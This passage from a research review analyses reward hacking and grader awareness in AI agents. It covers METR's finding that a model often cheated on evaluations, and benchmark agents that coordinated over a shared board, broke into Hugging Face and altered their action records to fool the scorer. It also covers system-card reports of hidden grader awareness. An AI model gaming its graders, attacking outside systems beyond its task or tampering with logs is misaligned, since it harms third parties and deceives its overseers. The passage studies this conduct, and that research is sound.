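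This matters for production systems because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its own models, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of how reward hacking in realistic training can lead to wider misbehaviour. The usual alternative is to penalise cheating directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared such penalties with inoculation prompting on a small model, and the best methods performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole. To use an inoculation prompt, the developer only has to anticipate the cheating, not detect it as a penalty requires.

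Whether the prompt permits cheating may also affect reward-seeking itself. When a prompt forbids cheating but the grader rewards it, every successful cheat strengthens a tendency to please the grader rather than obey the user. If the prompt permits cheating, a model that obeys the user and a model that pleases the grader behave the same way, so the reward no longer favours pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect inoculation prompting to help for this reason, though only partly. An experimenter could test this by training two copies of a model to cheat, one with permission and one without, and comparing their grader gaps.

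*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's attention to its grader instead. The method labels training examples by the kind of evaluation behind them, so that the model learns how behaviour should differ between weak and strong evaluation. The developer can then ask for behaviour suited to a stronger evaluation than any used in training. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments. A model trained this way is meant to adjust its behaviour to what it believes about its grader, so a large grader gap would be a sign that the method had worked.

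## Observations of frontier systems outside designed experiments

Frontier agents regularly work under scoring rules and prohibitions that nobody varies on purpose. Evaluators sometimes publish accounts of how the agents behaved. These accounts cover longer tasks and more capable agents than most controlled studies do, but they usually describe behaviour under only one set of incentives.

### A score that depends on how evaluators count cheating

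METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate the model's time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

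| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, so only counting cheating as success would put the model's time horizon beyond this task length.

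Each method depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the loophole. The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, is too low if the model could have solved those tasks honestly but cheated because it took less work. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that those tasks were no harder for the model than others of the same length, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Any undetected cheating counts as honest success under all three methods and makes all three estimates too high.

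METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judges that Sol is not significantly beyond other leading models. An evaluator could measure ability more directly by closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks.

The figures don't show how Sol responds to a penalty for cheating either. METR assigns the failing mark after a run ends, so the mark can affect the model's choices only if the prompt mentions it or the model expects it. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions. An experimenter could test how much the rate depends on the penalty by varying the penalty stated in the prompt.

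### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 of those then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

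OpenAI first reported that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI, concludes instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer. The essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* records the same change in explanation, from seeking answer keys to trying to understand the scorer.

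The best evidence for this judgement is that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They kept looking for a better method because they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and fail them for not using the specified weakness. About two days later, they broke into Hugging Face, hoping to learn from other agents' runs how the scorer worked.

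As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents expected, and an agent could have got a perfect score by simply submitting its flag. The mistake was understandable. One reader points out in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, that the benchmark's public code does penalise answers found by an unintended route. To predict what the agents did, a response model would have needed the scoring rule they believed in. Given the real rule, it would have predicted that they would submit their flags and stop.

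### Why disqualification did not deter them

The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

Disqualification is a poor deterrent in that situation. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a fail or a detected cheat earns nothing, and the scorer catches cheating with probability *d*. Cheating earns 1 − *d* on average, so an agent that would pass honestly with probability *p* gains by cheating when 1 − *d* is greater than *p*. On an impossible task *p* is zero, so cheating raises the expected score unless detection is certain. To deter an agent that maximizes its expected score, the designer would have to make detected cheating score worse than honest failure. If the scorer caught 90% of cheats, a deduction of just over 0.11 points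 would be enough.

An agent that expects a check also has a reason to interfere with it, as the causal diagrams of control incentives suggest. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, and all the alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. When the agents wrote about changing their records, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents thus put effort into what they thought the evaluation measured, as the multi-task model predicts. But nobody ran the same agents without the warning about other routes, so the incident can't show whether the warning reduced cheating overall or only changed its form.

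### The agents' stated motives

Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when joining peaked. The analysis allowed more than one motive per agent.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
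| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two motives are almost equally common, but when each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%. These categories overlap, because an agent may want records of other runs to learn how they were scored.

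Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The 100 agents also exchanged messages on the same board, so they are not 100 independent observations. The finding that agents kept working after they had the flags is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on these classifications.

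One direct test would be to tell new copies of the model that the scorer checks only the flag, then see whether they still took an interest in Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because about 95% of the agents had run on an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn, even from its own researchers.

### Prohibitions and the welfare of other agents

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One justified continuing by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and found no case of an agent trying to alert a human.

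The agents took the rule about the specified weakness far more seriously than the rule protecting an outside company. Some even warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case the scorer detected it. One would expect this contrast from agents that care about what the grader rewards, a tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured under controlled conditions. But the rules differed in purpose as well as expected enforcement, since the rule about the weakness defined success at the task.

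Many of these agents behaved in ways that fit a payoff model only if the payoffs include the success of other agents. Some ran experiments that risked ending their own runs to provide information for the others. The sacrifice was sometimes small. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own utility was probably near zero already, since it expected the scorer to disqualify it. Another abandoned a risky experiment because it estimated the danger to its own task at more than 10% and the likely benefit at less than 5%. The concern for other agents may have come from training, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

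Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. That figure covers only agents that had found the board, since the investigators got most of their transcripts by searching for those agents. Tens of thousands of agents ran on the same benchmark, and the investigation doesn't cover what the rest did. Developers therefore can't use it to estimate how often an agent with an impossible task will start to cheat.

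### Grader awareness in system cards

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card, a report on how the model performed in tests. Several cards from 2026 cover grader awareness, meaning signs in a model's reasoning or internal activity that it is taking account of how its work will be scored. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on grader awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

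Højmark and colleagues summarise two later findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor reading the network's internal activations instead of its text detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 increasingly tracks whether its environment can be exploited for reward, and that this can affect its behaviour.

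A monitor could flag 5% of episodes under quite different true rates. If it catches every real case but also wrongly flags 4% of the other episodes, the true rate is about 1%. If it misses half of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other episodes, the true rate is about 6%.

Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, gives more detail from the Fable 5 card. It reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, and active exploitation in 6%. In real deployment, awareness was about 3%. The 24% figure covers only high-risk coding environments, so the increase from 5% for Opus 4.8 is not evidence of a trend. The lower deployment figure does not show that grader awareness stops when nobody is scoring the model, because deployed models also do different tasks. According to the blog, the awareness affected how Fable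 5 presented its work, for example how much it hedged, but not the code itself.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, since it might think about the grader and still do what the user wants. Researchers could test whether this awareness affects the model's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity that the monitor detects.

### Self-reporting and missing cases

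The developers of these models also control much of the evidence about them. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the card's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of Sol, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

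The published cases also include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. If one model cheats in 5% of runs and evaluators catch every case, while another cheats in 10% and they catch half, both have a detected cheating rate of 5%. METR regards Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. It says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Penalising detected cheating can lead a model either to cheat less or to hide its cheating better, because both avoid the penalty.

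### Changes in price, quota or sanction

Ordinary business decisions could provide better evidence. An operator might double the price of a search for some of its deployed agents and leave it unchanged for others. Suppose the first group's searches fall from 40 to 25 per 100 tasks, while the second group's fall from 40 to 35 because the tasks have become easier. The price change then accounts for about 10 of the first group's 15-search drop. Several such price changes would show part of a response curve and might reveal a switching point. To interpret the curve, the operator would also have to record whether the agents had been told the new price and whether it updated their weights in the meantime.

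Neither METR's evaluation of Sol nor the Hugging Face investigation includes a comparison like this. The investigation does record that on 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software earlier agents had used to leave one another messages, which erased those messages. New agents started on 7 July and were exchanging messages by the next day. They can't have learned to do this from the old messages, but they may have learned it in training, where OpenAI's agents had used message boards since May.

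On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. Some noticed they had lost access and waited for it to return, and one told the others that its access had stopped working. Activity on the board had already fallen sharply because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those runs. Comparing the number of messages before and after the lockout would therefore overstate its effect.
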